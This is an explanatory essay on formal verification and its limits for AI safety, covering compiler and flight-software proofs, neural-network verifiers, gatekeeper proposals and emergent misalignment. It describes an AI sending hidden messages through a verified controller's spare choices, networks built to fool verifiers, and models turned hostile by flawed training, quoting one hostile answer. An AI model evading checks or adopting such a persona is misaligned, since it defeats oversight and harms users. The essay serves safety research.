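The best independent check on a program proved correct came from Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011). For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, they built Csmith, a tool that tests compilers by writing random but valid C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the answers. A compiler whose version gave a different answer from the rest was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of eleven compilers, some of which companies use for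 safety-critical equipment.

One of the eleven was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of the program they translate. Csmith found bugs there too. In one case, the translated program treated the statement "−1 is less than or equal to x" as false, although x could only be 0 or 1. That bug and five similar ones were in the first stage, which had no proof. Another problem came from an incomplete description of the processor. Yang and colleagues found no errors in the proved middle stages after about six years of processor time, though they found errors in those stages of every other compiler. This is strong evidence because they had designed Csmith mainly to test those stages. CompCert's developer responded to the first bugs by extending the proof to cover more of the first stage.

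### A helicopter under attack

The American military research agency DARPA tried similar methods on whole vehicles in its HACMS programme, which began in 2012. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how professional hackers first attacked the unmodified vehicles. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, crashed its operator's computer and took over the controls. They also soon controlled the flight computer of Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Boeing's engineers had believed it was immune to such attacks, according to DARPA's *HACMS*.

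The defenders then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines. They proved that the new software had none of the memory errors that many attacks rely on, and that it ignored any message without valid credentials. The hackers got six weeks with the source code and design documents but failed to break in.

In the next, harder test, the defenders used seL4 to divide a computer on each vehicle into two partitions. One held the flight-critical code, and the other ran camera software that had not been formally verified. This time the hackers started with full control of the camera partition. They destroyed the camera software while the quadcopter was flying, but the flight controls kept working. DARPA repeated the experiment on the helicopter with two test pilots aboard, and again the hackers could not get out of the partition.

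Both accounts come from people connected with the programme, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the proofs from that of the redesign. The original quadcopter had no security, so a conventional rewrite that checked credentials would also have stopped some of the attacks. The rules of the main trials excluded physical tampering, and the defenders assumed that the hardware was sound and couldn't prevent radio jamming. The partition test is still impressive, because attackers who were already inside the machine could not reach the controls.

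Formal methods have spread slowly. Fisher and colleagues consider a full proof of all software far beyond current abilities, and recommend proving the parts that protect everything else, such as kernels and compilers. They cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* describes plans for a trial on military drones, about thirteen years after HACMS began.

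### Bugs at the edge of the proof

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. These systems keep copies of data on several computers and follow a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages, so that the copies agree even when a machine fails. The researchers found 16 bugs:

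| Where the bug was | Number | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved program to the network and disk | 11 | A server expected each request to arrive in one piece, and crashed when it received half |
| Tools that run the proof | 3 | When the proof-checker crashed, another tool reported that the program had passed |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a test program could never fail |

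The second example is worse than an ordinary bug because a developer could have received a certificate of correctness for any program, even a plainly wrong one. But the researchers found no bugs in the protocols themselves, which are hard to get right. They also found 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs, with at least one in each system.

Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the bug totals, because the unproved systems are much larger and have far more users. But most of the reported bugs were in parts of the system that a typical proof doesn't cover. The 12 protocol bugs made up about 2 percent of the 555 that the researchers sampled, while storage and management tools accounted for 70 percent. A flawless proof of the protocol would have prevented some especially subtle failures but left almost all the reported bugs.

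Most of the 16 bugs in the proved systems were easy to look for because they lay in a few hundred lines of code where proved code interacted with everything else. A set of fairly simple tests aimed at those lines could detect 13 of the 16.

### When the specification is wrong

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has studied accidents for decades, argues that most serious software accidents come from wrong requirements or from unplanned interactions between parts that each work as intended, and have little to do with code that departs from its specification. Like the design errors that worried Borning, these problems can stay hidden until an unusual situation exposes them. Making every part more reliable wouldn't prevent such accidents, because no part has failed.

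Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined software errors with potentially significant or catastrophic effects on NASA's Voyager (87 errors) and Galileo (122 errors) probes. They arose most often because the written requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed, or because programmers misunderstood how the software connected with the rest of the system. Engineers found these errors while testing the assembled software. Earlier tests of the separate parts had presumably removed many simple coding slips, so the sample probably contains a larger share of errors of the kind Leveson describes than the original code did, but these were also the errors that every earlier check had missed. Lutz and Mikulski later found, in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, that engineers go on discovering requirements even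 after a spacecraft is in use.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the clearest recent case. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in certain manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle.

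The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the sensor it was using read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots pulled it up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than twenty times before the aircraft hit the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after another false reading. The two crashes killed 346 people.

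The code did what Boeing had specified. The faults were in the decisions behind it:

- MCAS relied on a single sensor, so one false reading could set it off.
- It could act again after the pilots had corrected it, and there was no limit on how often.
- Boeing had increased how far each activation could move the tail, without properly reassessing the danger.
- Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds, although many did not know that MCAS existed.

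Boeing had also rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Under DO-178C, the severity rating determines how much checking the software gets, so a rating that is too low weakens every later check. But here, even the strictest checks (Level A) or a complete proof would only have confirmed that the code matched a dangerous specification. Boeing's corrected version compares the two sensors, acts only once for each event, and can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the controls.

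None of those corrections is unusual. Comparing sensors stopped the American nuclear false alarms, and engineers had known for decades not to let one sensor control something that could crash an aircraft. The 737 MAX failed at validation, which is a strong reason not to rely on verification alone but only a weak reason to doubt careful engineering.

### When the code is wrong

The best-known exception to Leveson's rule is the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with radiation. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died. Leveson and her colleague Clark Turner traced several of the accidents to errors in the code.

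One of these errors involved a number that the program used to decide whether to check the position of the machine's moving parts before firing. It ran the check if the number was anything but zero. The program added 1 to the number on each pass through a loop, instead of setting it to 1. The computer stored the number in a single byte, which can hold only values from 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it went back to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the beam could fire at full power with the equipment in the wrong place. A tester could easily miss this error. Someone trying to prove that the beam never fires without a check would have found it, because the proof fails when the program adds 1 to 255.

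In another case, an operator corrected a mistake on the screen within about eight seconds, while the machine was still adjusting its magnets. The program didn't register the correction and treated the patient with a mixture of two settings. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same software error, but it hurt nobody because separate electrical and mechanical devices blocked the beam when the settings didn't match. The manufacturer left these devices out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. Either better code or the old hardware would have prevented these overdoses.

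The Therac-25 also suggests a reason for the pattern Leveson describes, which is that good verification prevents most accidents from coding errors and leaves those from bad requirements. One person had written most of the Therac-25's software, with little documentation or systematic testing, and coding errors killed people. Such errors rarely kill people in aviation, where engineers check code much more strictly. Suppose that half of 100 accidents come from coding errors and half from bad requirements. If better verification prevented nine in ten of the accidents from coding errors, 55 accidents would remain, and 50 of them (91 percent) would come from bad requirements.

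### What carries over to AI

A proof can remove a whole class of faults at once, which is the most useful lesson for the code that surrounds a trained model. An intruder trying to steal model weights, or a misaligned AI trying to leave its isolated test environment, would search for the kind of error that the seL4 proof excludes. With those errors gone, thefts, escapes and accidents would have to come from weaknesses the proof doesn't cover, such as flawed hardware, badly written connecting code or overly generous permissions.

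The camera partition in HACMS is a good precedent for confining an untrusted program, and engineers could confine a trained model this way without proving anything about the model itself. But the helicopter could fly without its camera, so the flight software could ignore whatever the partition sent, whereas people run an AI model to use its output. On the 737 MAX, the false reading reached MCAS through a channel the designers had deliberately left open, and MCAS acted on it as they had specified. A proved kernel could restrict a model to its permitted channels, but engineers would still have to decide what the model may send through them and what other systems may do in response.

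## Can these methods be applied to a trained AI model?

These methods can so far be applied to trained models only in part. Researchers can prove narrow facts about fairly small models, for example that slight changes to a picture won't change the label a model gives it. They can't yet prove anything as definite about the general behaviour of a large language model, because it is too big for the tools and has no complete specification to check against. The main alternative is to check each action the model proposes before it is carried out, without proving anything about the model itself. This looks workable where engineers can model the surroundings well, as in a cold store or perhaps a power grid, but much less so for new viruses or human behaviour, which matter more for extinction.

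### No line of code to check

The proof of seL4 showed that its code met a specification, but a trained model has neither code nor a specification in a form that such a proof could use. The code that carries out the model's arithmetic would be the same for a harmless model and one that would kill people, and nobody can reliably determine a model's aims from its weights.

Aviation's rules on how thoroughly tests must exercise code are of little use for trained models, for a similar reason. A typical neural network (the kind of mathematical function that most trained models use) does the same multiplications and additions on every input, so a single test can run all of its code. An engineer who met the rules in full would still know almost nothing about how the model behaves.

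The specification is the harder problem. A developer could write down the rule "never help anyone make a weapon that could kill millions", but to prove that a model follows it, they would have to state it as a mathematical condition on inputs and outputs. People can judge answers one at a time, but this condition would have to define in advance which of all possible answers count as help. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist might ask the same question about how a virus enters a cell, and the right answer may depend on who is asking and what they already know.

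Some trained models perform tasks narrow enough to specify. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers describing the situation and scores five possible pieces of advice. Researchers have written ten properties for these networks. One of them, which can be stated with a few inequalities, forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching.

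### What a neural-network verifier proves

Most work on proving things about trained models concerns robustness, which means that small changes to an input leave the answer unchanged. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, give the usual definition. Take a picture *x*₀ that the network correctly labels *y*, and let *f*ₖ(*x*) be the score it gives to label *k* for a picture *x*. The margin μ(*x*) is the smallest lead that the correct label has over any other:

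μ(*x*) = the minimum of *f*ᵧ(*x*) − *f*ₖ(*x*) over every label *k* other than *y*.

The network is robust at *x*₀ if μ(*x*) is above zero for every picture *x* whose pixel values each differ from those of *x*₀ by at most a chosen amount ε. Testing can't establish this because there are too many pictures to check. Even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each may shift by up to two steps in either direction, the number of possible pictures has more than 2,000 digits.

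A verifier therefore works with ranges. Suppose the margin of a very small network is 0.5 + *a* − *b*, where *a* is the larger of 0 and *x* + 1, *b* is the larger of 0 and *x*, and the input *x* lies between −2 and 2. Taken separately, *a* lies between 0 and 3 and *b* between 0 and 2. Based on these ranges, the margin could be as low as 0.5 + 0 − 2 = −1.5, so the proof fails.

But *a* and *b* depend on the same *x*, so they can't take those values together. The verifier can account for this by splitting the problem into cases. If *x* is at least 0, the margin is 0.5 + (*x* + 1) − *x* = 1.5. If *x* is between −1 and 0, *b* is zero and the margin is at least 0.5. If *x* is below −1, both *a* and *b* are zero and the margin is 0.5. The margin is positive in every case, which completes the proof.

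These cases are why verification time grows so fast. Each unit like *a* or *b*, called a neuron, is either at zero or above it, so *n* neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons each, and 2³⁰⁰ is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good verifiers rule out huge numbers of combinations at once, but no known method is fast on every network. One set of test problems consists of logic puzzles turned into networks, so a verifier that was fast on all networks would also solve all such puzzles quickly. Computer scientists have looked for such a method for decades, and most doubt that one exists.

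Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report what the best tools now attempt. These are some of the problems they set:

| Network | Number of weights | What the tool must prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence keep its classification |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice obeys the written properties |
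| Classifier for small pictures | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Slight changes to the pixels leave the label unchanged |
| VGGNet-16, a classifier for larger pictures | 138 million | Changes to one pixel, or up to all of them, leave the label unchanged |

The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and the rest with a counterexample. But the teams vote on which problems to include, so the score doesn't show how often verification would succeed on networks chosen for other reasons.

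The proofs also guarantee only a narrow property. One classifier, trained to be robust, labels 83.5 percent of small test pictures correctly. For 66 percent, the winning tool could prove that the label stays correct when each pixel value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. With a wider version of the same network, the number of cases the tool could not settle in 1,000 seconds rose from 658 to 1,433 out of 10,000.

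The sentence classifier comes closest to a chatbot. One version recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. But a much larger language model first turns the sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that takes those numbers as input. If the larger model misrepresents an unusual phrasing, the chatbot may mislead the user even though the proof holds.

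A language model with three billion weights, small by current standards, is more than twenty times the size of the largest network in the competition. Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used program for testing software and likes formal verification, says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that models of a few billion weights are far too large for these tools. Even a much faster verifier wouldn't solve the problem of what to prove. Robustness makes sense for pictures, because a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, but changing one word in a request for help can rightly change the answer.

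### Faults in the verifiers

A verifier is itself a program and can have bugs. The people who run these competitions usually don't know the right answers, so nobody would notice if every tool made the same mistake. Troxell and colleagues avoided this by constructing 225 problems whose networks they could prove robust by hand. Five leading verifiers each proved between 105 and 193 of these. In most of the other cases, the tool ran out of time or couldn't handle that type of network.

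Several of the tools also wrongly reported that some networks were not robust, mostly because of how the tools handled rounding when the allowed change was very close to the largest safe one. These false alarms waste effort but don't endanger anyone.

A bug in one popular verifier was more serious. To show that changes to a picture of a cat would not alter the network's label, the tool had to rule out every other label, such as dog, fox and truck. Under certain settings, it kept only the result for the last label it checked. It could find a change that switched the label to dog, then show that no change switched it to truck, and report the network as robust. The developers have since fixed the bug.

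Rounding can also cause false guarantees. A computer keeps only so many digits, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In ordinary double precision, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such differences and behave one way in the verifier's calculation and another way on the machine where they will run. These networks fooled every verifier tested. A developer is unlikely to build such a network by accident, but a saboteur could.

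General-purpose software verifiers do poorly on neural network code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports tests of seven such verifiers on 912 problems. Most verdicts were inconclusive, and about 3 percent were wrong.

These are ordinary software faults with ordinary remedies. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers eventually to produce a proof that a separate program can check, so that users don't have to trust the verifier. Such proofs would matter even more as AI takes over the programming. Anthropic's Claude did most of the work on *vibecheck*, which came second in 2026, over two months, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for the tool.

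### Checking the plan instead of the model

Since nobody can prove much about a large model, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) to put a checker between the model and the world. The model suggests an action, and the action goes ahead only if the checker can prove it safe. The design has three parts:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of what each action could lead to;
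- a safety specification, which states the outcomes to avoid;
- a verifier, which proves that, according to the world model, the action stays within the specification.

An invented example shows how they work together. A vaccine store must stay between 2 and 8 degrees Celsius. To save electricity, an AI decides every ten minutes whether to run the cooler. The safety specification is that the temperature stays within those limits for the next hour.

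The engineers can't predict the temperature exactly, because it depends on the weather and on how often people open the door. Their world model therefore gives ranges. In ten minutes with the cooler off, the temperature rises by between 0.2 and 0.5 degrees. With the cooler on, it falls by between 0.3 and 0.6. The store is now at 6 degrees, and the AI proposes to leave the cooler off for half an hour and then run it for half an hour. The verifier adds up the extremes:

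| Minutes from now | Cooler in the last ten minutes | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Off | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| 20 | Off | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| 30 | Off | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| 40 | On | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| 50 | On | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| 60 | On | 4.8 | 6.6 |

Every figure is within the limits, so the plan goes ahead. If the AI had proposed leaving the cooler off for 50 minutes, the temperature could have reached as much as 8.5 degrees, so the verifier would have rejected the plan and an ordinary thermostat would have taken over. The plan might have been harmless, since the temperature might have reached only 7 degrees, but the specification rules out any plan that could exceed the limits.

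The calculation would be the same even if the AI had billions of weights, and whatever its aims were. The proposal's great attraction is that an engineer can answer a question about a cold store instead of one about the model that nobody can answer.

The verifier in the example would also miss hidden messages, because neither the world model nor the specification covers them. An hour contains six decisions, so there are 64 possible plans, and 57 of them pass. A misaligned AI could choose among those 57 to send roughly one letter of the alphabet per hour to anyone watching the electricity meter. Critics of the proposal worry about this kind of hidden effect, which a clever AI could look for and a human reviewer might miss.

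### The claim that proof is the only path

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro go further in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argue that proof is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They reason that no intelligence, however great, can prove a false statement or do what is provably impossible. People could therefore demand a proof of safety with every action an AI recommends, even if they understood nothing about how the AI works. Finding such a proof may take extraordinary ability, but a short, simple program can check each step.

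This is a good answer to the worry that a superior mind would persuade the people guarding it to let it go, since persuasion doesn't work on a proof checker. The word "only" is less well supported. If a guarantee means a proof, then almost by definition nothing else provides one. Tegmark and Omohundro distinguish a world that turns out to be safe from one in which people have very good reason to expect safety. Their argument concerns the second, so it doesn't show that AI developed by other means would be likely to kill anyone.

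The proof also has to be based on an accurate description of the world, because an AI that can't prove a false theorem can still prove a true one about an inaccurate description.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson argues this point in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. One of his examples is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers proved that its software would run as designed, but the proof didn't cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. Hatfield-Dodds adds that a world model doesn't solve this problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather they spend that time asking directly what could go wrong.

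Nora Ammann, who worked with Dalrymple to defend the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be true without being exact. For example, "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" can be correct even if nobody can say whether it will be 20 or 30. A model that gives wide enough ranges also doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions. She also argues that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, but that in this one they are written down where others can inspect them.

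Her reply works for the vaccine store, where physics and a few weeks of measurements give ranges that are both reliable and narrow enough to use. The engineers could easily give a reliable range by saying that the temperature might change by up to 50 degrees in ten minutes, but then the verifier would reject every plan.

This problem is especially severe in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested requiring proof that DNA made to order by machines is safe. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dickson objects that predicting the effect of a new virus would mean simulating an entire human body for years. In 2022, a leading research group simulated a single cell, far simpler than a human one, for twenty minutes of its life. The strongest guarantee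 anyone could give about an unfamiliar genome might be that its effects would fall somewhere between harmless and lethal.

Defenders of the proposal say critics have exaggerated what it requires. They rightly point out that a DNA synthesiser could be proven to refuse to make certain known pathogens without anyone having to simulate a body. Such a machine would be valuable, but proving this is close to ordinary software verification, because the proof only covers how the machine compares an order with a list. A pathogen that isn't on the list would get through, and anyone seriously trying to cause extinction would have a strong reason to design a new one.

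Ammann has two further answers to the objection that models are always incomplete. The first is a monitor that compares the world model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a simpler backup if they differ. If a driver leaves the door of the vaccine store open and the temperature rises by 0.9 degrees in ten minutes, the monitor detects that the rise is outside the predicted range and the backup thermostat takes over. If the store started at 6 degrees, this would happen at 6.9, but if it started at 7.5, the store would already be too warm, at 8.4. A monitor therefore helps against errors that build up gradually, but not against actions that people can't undo, such as the release of a virus.

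Ammann's other answer is that even short guarantees are useful. Dickson says that guarantees would hold only over short periods, and Ammann agrees that how long they can last is an open question. In the store, the verifier only needs to check every ten minutes that the backup could still recover, rather than predict the temperature an hour ahead. If the temperature is 7.5 degrees or lower, another ten minutes without cooling can't take it above 8, and the thermostat can then bring it down.

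Guarantees can also be probabilistic. A verifier might prove that the chance of failure in any hour is at most one in a million. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the chance of failure could still reach just under 1 percent. That is acceptable for a vaccine store but far too high if a failure could cause human extinction.

Ammann also expects AI to help people build better world models, faster and for more complicated systems. Her example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest part to model, but the researchers found that treating it as three imaginary springs was accurate enough for the robot to beat most humans. Ammann acknowledges that they had no proven limit on the error this introduced. The robot is therefore good evidence that rough models can be useful, but not that they can provide guarantees.

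### Does mathematics rule it out?

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) makes a more sweeping objection, arguing that nobody could prove a system safe even if it were. A famous result in computer science seems to support this. Suppose a program called Judge could always determine correctly whether any given program would ever do harm. Someone could then write a program called Contrary that runs Judge on Contrary's own code, does harm if the verdict is "safe", and does nothing if the verdict is "harmful". Judge is wrong either way, so no program can always answer this question correctly. Computer scientists call such questions undecidable.

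The usual answer is to allow Judge a third verdict, "not proved", and to run only programs that it has proved safe. Contrary would then never be run. The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but engineers don't need one, because they can write programs that are easy to prove things about. The seL4 team did this, which let them produce a proof for their kernel that no automatic method could produce for all possible kernels. However, Judge will also reject many harmless programs, and if it rejects all the useful ones, people will stop using it.

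The theorem matters even less for a trained model. A network of fixed size that accepts inputs of limited length has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could check them all, but doing so would take too long.

*On Controllability of AI* also quotes a better argument from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. He doubts that anyone could prove in advance that an AI would keep to its original goal, unless it were an imaginary design that needs impossible amounts of computing power. Even then, he says, a proof that relies on current physics might fail when physicists revise their theories. Checking each plan avoids part of this difficulty, because it works even if the AI's goals change. A revision of physics could still undermine the check, but that is a remote worry compared with a world model that leaves out the electricity meter.

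The rule "Run only what you can prove safe" also has a practical weakness, because it protects people only if every developer obeys it. Hatfield-Dodds expects fully verifiable software to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. A company that skipped the checks could offer a more capable product sooner.

### The British programme changes its aims

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple founded at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the British government's funder of ambitious research. Its first thesis, from early 2024, set out a plan for researchers to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees. That demonstration would help build agreement that powerful AI should act in the world only through a "gatekeeper", a checker like the one in the vaccine store.

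In May 2026 the programme published a second thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, by Ammann, who had become the programme's director. She writes that the programme cancelled its plan to train specialised models because AI had advanced faster than expected, and moved the £18 million it had set aside for this to tools for writing and checking proofs. She also writes that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

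The programme's new goal is to have large numbers of AI agents produce software and other designs, along with proofs that the designs are correct. The first application is cybersecurity, and Ammann cites the HACMS helicopter as evidence that verified software can withstand determined attackers. The tools are also meant for power grids, medical devices and scientific models, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

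This is a retreat from the original ambition, at least for now. Secure software would deny a hostile AI some opportunities, but it wouldn't require the AI to prove anything before acting. It is also the kind of work where formal methods have the best record. If AI takes over writing proofs, people could spend their time on the specifications, where Ammann thinks most of the remaining trust would lie. Part of the money goes to helping people find hidden assumptions in the specifications.

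The plan depends on AI systems that people can't fully trust. A proof checker should catch a faulty proof no matter who wrote it, but a misleading specification is harder to catch. Ammann lists as an open question whether the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030.

### Why Dalrymple became more optimistic

In January 2026 Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the new figure assumes no further progress on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. He lowered his estimate because he had found current models to be better aligned than he had anticipated, not because proofs had improved. This made him optimistic about using trustworthy but weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

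Other researchers quoted by Transformer explain the good behaviour by saying that models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they pick up an understanding of human values before anyone tries to teach them. Another explanation is that progress has been gradual enough for developers to make mistakes and correct them. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety in December 2025, thinks current methods will be enough.

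The doubts are about systems that don't exist yet. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has been pleasantly surprised by how well supervision works so far, but expects many methods to stop working once models are far more capable than people.

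Dalrymple's new estimate rests on how models have behaved so far, which is the sort of evidence that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* considers too weak for the most dangerous systems. He could consistently hold both views, because the paper asks for high confidence that a system is safe, and a 5 percent chance of extinction falls far short of that.

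## Can ordinary bugs in training and testing make a model dangerous?

Ordinary bugs can give a model aims its developers never intended, and can let it act outside its intended test environment. In 2019 a reversed sign in OpenAI's training code produced a model that wrote the kind of text people had rated worst. More recent experiments show that a narrow flaw, such as insecure code in the training examples or a test that a program can pass by cheating, can make a model hostile in unrelated situations. Most of these flaws are easy to fix once found, but a programmer can't directly correct the way a model generalises from them.

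### A reversed sign

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried to make GPT-2, an early language model, continue passages from books in a happy tone. Paid labellers looked at four continuations at a time and picked the most positive. The researchers used about 5,000 of these choices to train a second model to predict how much people would like a text. They then trained GPT-2 further to write text that got a higher predicted score, called the reward.

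A text can score well and still be nonsense, so they subtracted a penalty for drift. Drift is large when the newly trained model is much likelier to write the text than the original GPT-2 was. Leaving out a constant, the first line below is the reward they intended and the second is the one their program used after someone reorganised the code:

reward = happiness − drift

reward = −happiness − drift

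Only one sign differs. If the bug had reversed the whole sum, the model would have earned points for drifting, and the result would have been gibberish. But the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the two reversals cancelled there and the model still had to write natural English. Some invented scores show the difference:

| Continuation | Happiness | Drift | Intended reward | Whole sum reversed | Actual bug |
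|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cheerful sentence | 3 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| An obscene sentence | −4 | 1 | −5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 |

The cheerful sentence scores highest under the intended reward, gibberish scores highest if the whole sum is reversed, and the obscene sentence scores highest with the actual bug. The instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model quickly learned to write only that, even when the opening was innocent.

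The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only when training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests borrowing the Andon cord from Toyota's factories, so that any labeller who saw something wrong could stop the training. An automatic check would have been quicker. Before each run, the program could compute the final reward for one cheerful sentence and one obscene one, and exit if the obscene one scored higher. The fault was entirely in the engineering, since the model did what it was rewarded for.

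A forum post, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, discusses whether the same mistake in a far more powerful system could lead to an outcome even worse than extinction. The case weakens the assumption that a broken program will produce a useless model. If developers carefully describe the worst outcome in the reward so that the model will avoid it, a flipped sign would make that outcome the target. Of RAND's four requirements for extinction, a bug like this could supply the objective without anyone wanting it, but not control over physical systems or the ability to survive without people. An error this glaring is also hard to miss once somebody looks. A subtler error in the reward would be more worrying, because developers might release the model before noticing it.

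The same project had a subtler problem that involved no coding error. When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise, using 60,000 comparisons, it learned to copy whole sentences, which made up 71 percent of its output on Reddit posts and 98 percent on news articles. The labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96 percent of comparisons for the posts and 84 percent for the articles, but the researchers thought the human summaries were better. They had told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and a labeller in a hurry can check for copied sentences quickly. A test of the reward's sign would not have caught this. The mistake was in validation, as it was on the 737 MAX, and the researchers found it by reading the output and comparing it with what they had wanted.

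### Insecure code and hostile answers

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that flawed programming examples could make a model hostile in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. They further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security vulnerability the assistant didn't mention. The model learned to write insecure code, but its other answers changed too. When a researcher asked it for three philosophical thoughts, one was "Humans should be enslaved by AI," according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the retrained model gave answers of this sort to about 20 percent of neutral, open-ended questions, while the original model never did. Researchers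 call the effect emergent misalignment.

Betley's team used two control groups of models. One was trained on secure answers to the same requests. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Neither group became broadly hostile in the original tests. The second control is more informative because only the apparent reason for writing the code had changed. Betley's team suggested that a model trained on code with vulnerabilities the user didn't ask for and wasn't told about picks up the character of someone who would do that to a user.

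In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found evidence for this explanation in the model's internal activity. They reproduced the effect and showed that training on bad advice also causes it. GPT-4o trained on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank or running a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. The researchers then compared the model's activity before and after training and found a pattern they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o made it malicious, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better.

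One of their experiments comes close to a deliberate sign error. They trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers instead of accurate ones, and the model became misaligned well beyond the subject of the training. The grader supplies only a number for each answer, which is far too little information to teach a model a whole malicious character. Wang and colleagues therefore think the training draws on something the model has already learned, presumably from human writing. This complicates the hopeful explanation that models behave well because they have absorbed human values from human writing, since they have evidently absorbed malicious characters from it too.

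The control results have held up less well than the main result. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 2 to 5 percent of cases after training on insecure code, 6 to 7 percent from the educational control, and none from the untouched model. The samples were small and the margins of error wide, so the control may not have been worse than the model trained on insecure code, but it did give misaligned answers.

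Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) offer a likely reason in *Conditional misalignment*. They retrained GPT-4.1 on the educational examples, and it looked almost perfectly well behaved on the usual questions. When they added a note to the same questions about preparing materials for a class, which made them resemble the training examples, 7.1 percent of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note. The rate for the older GPT-4o was only 0.3 percent, so the size of the effect depends on the model.

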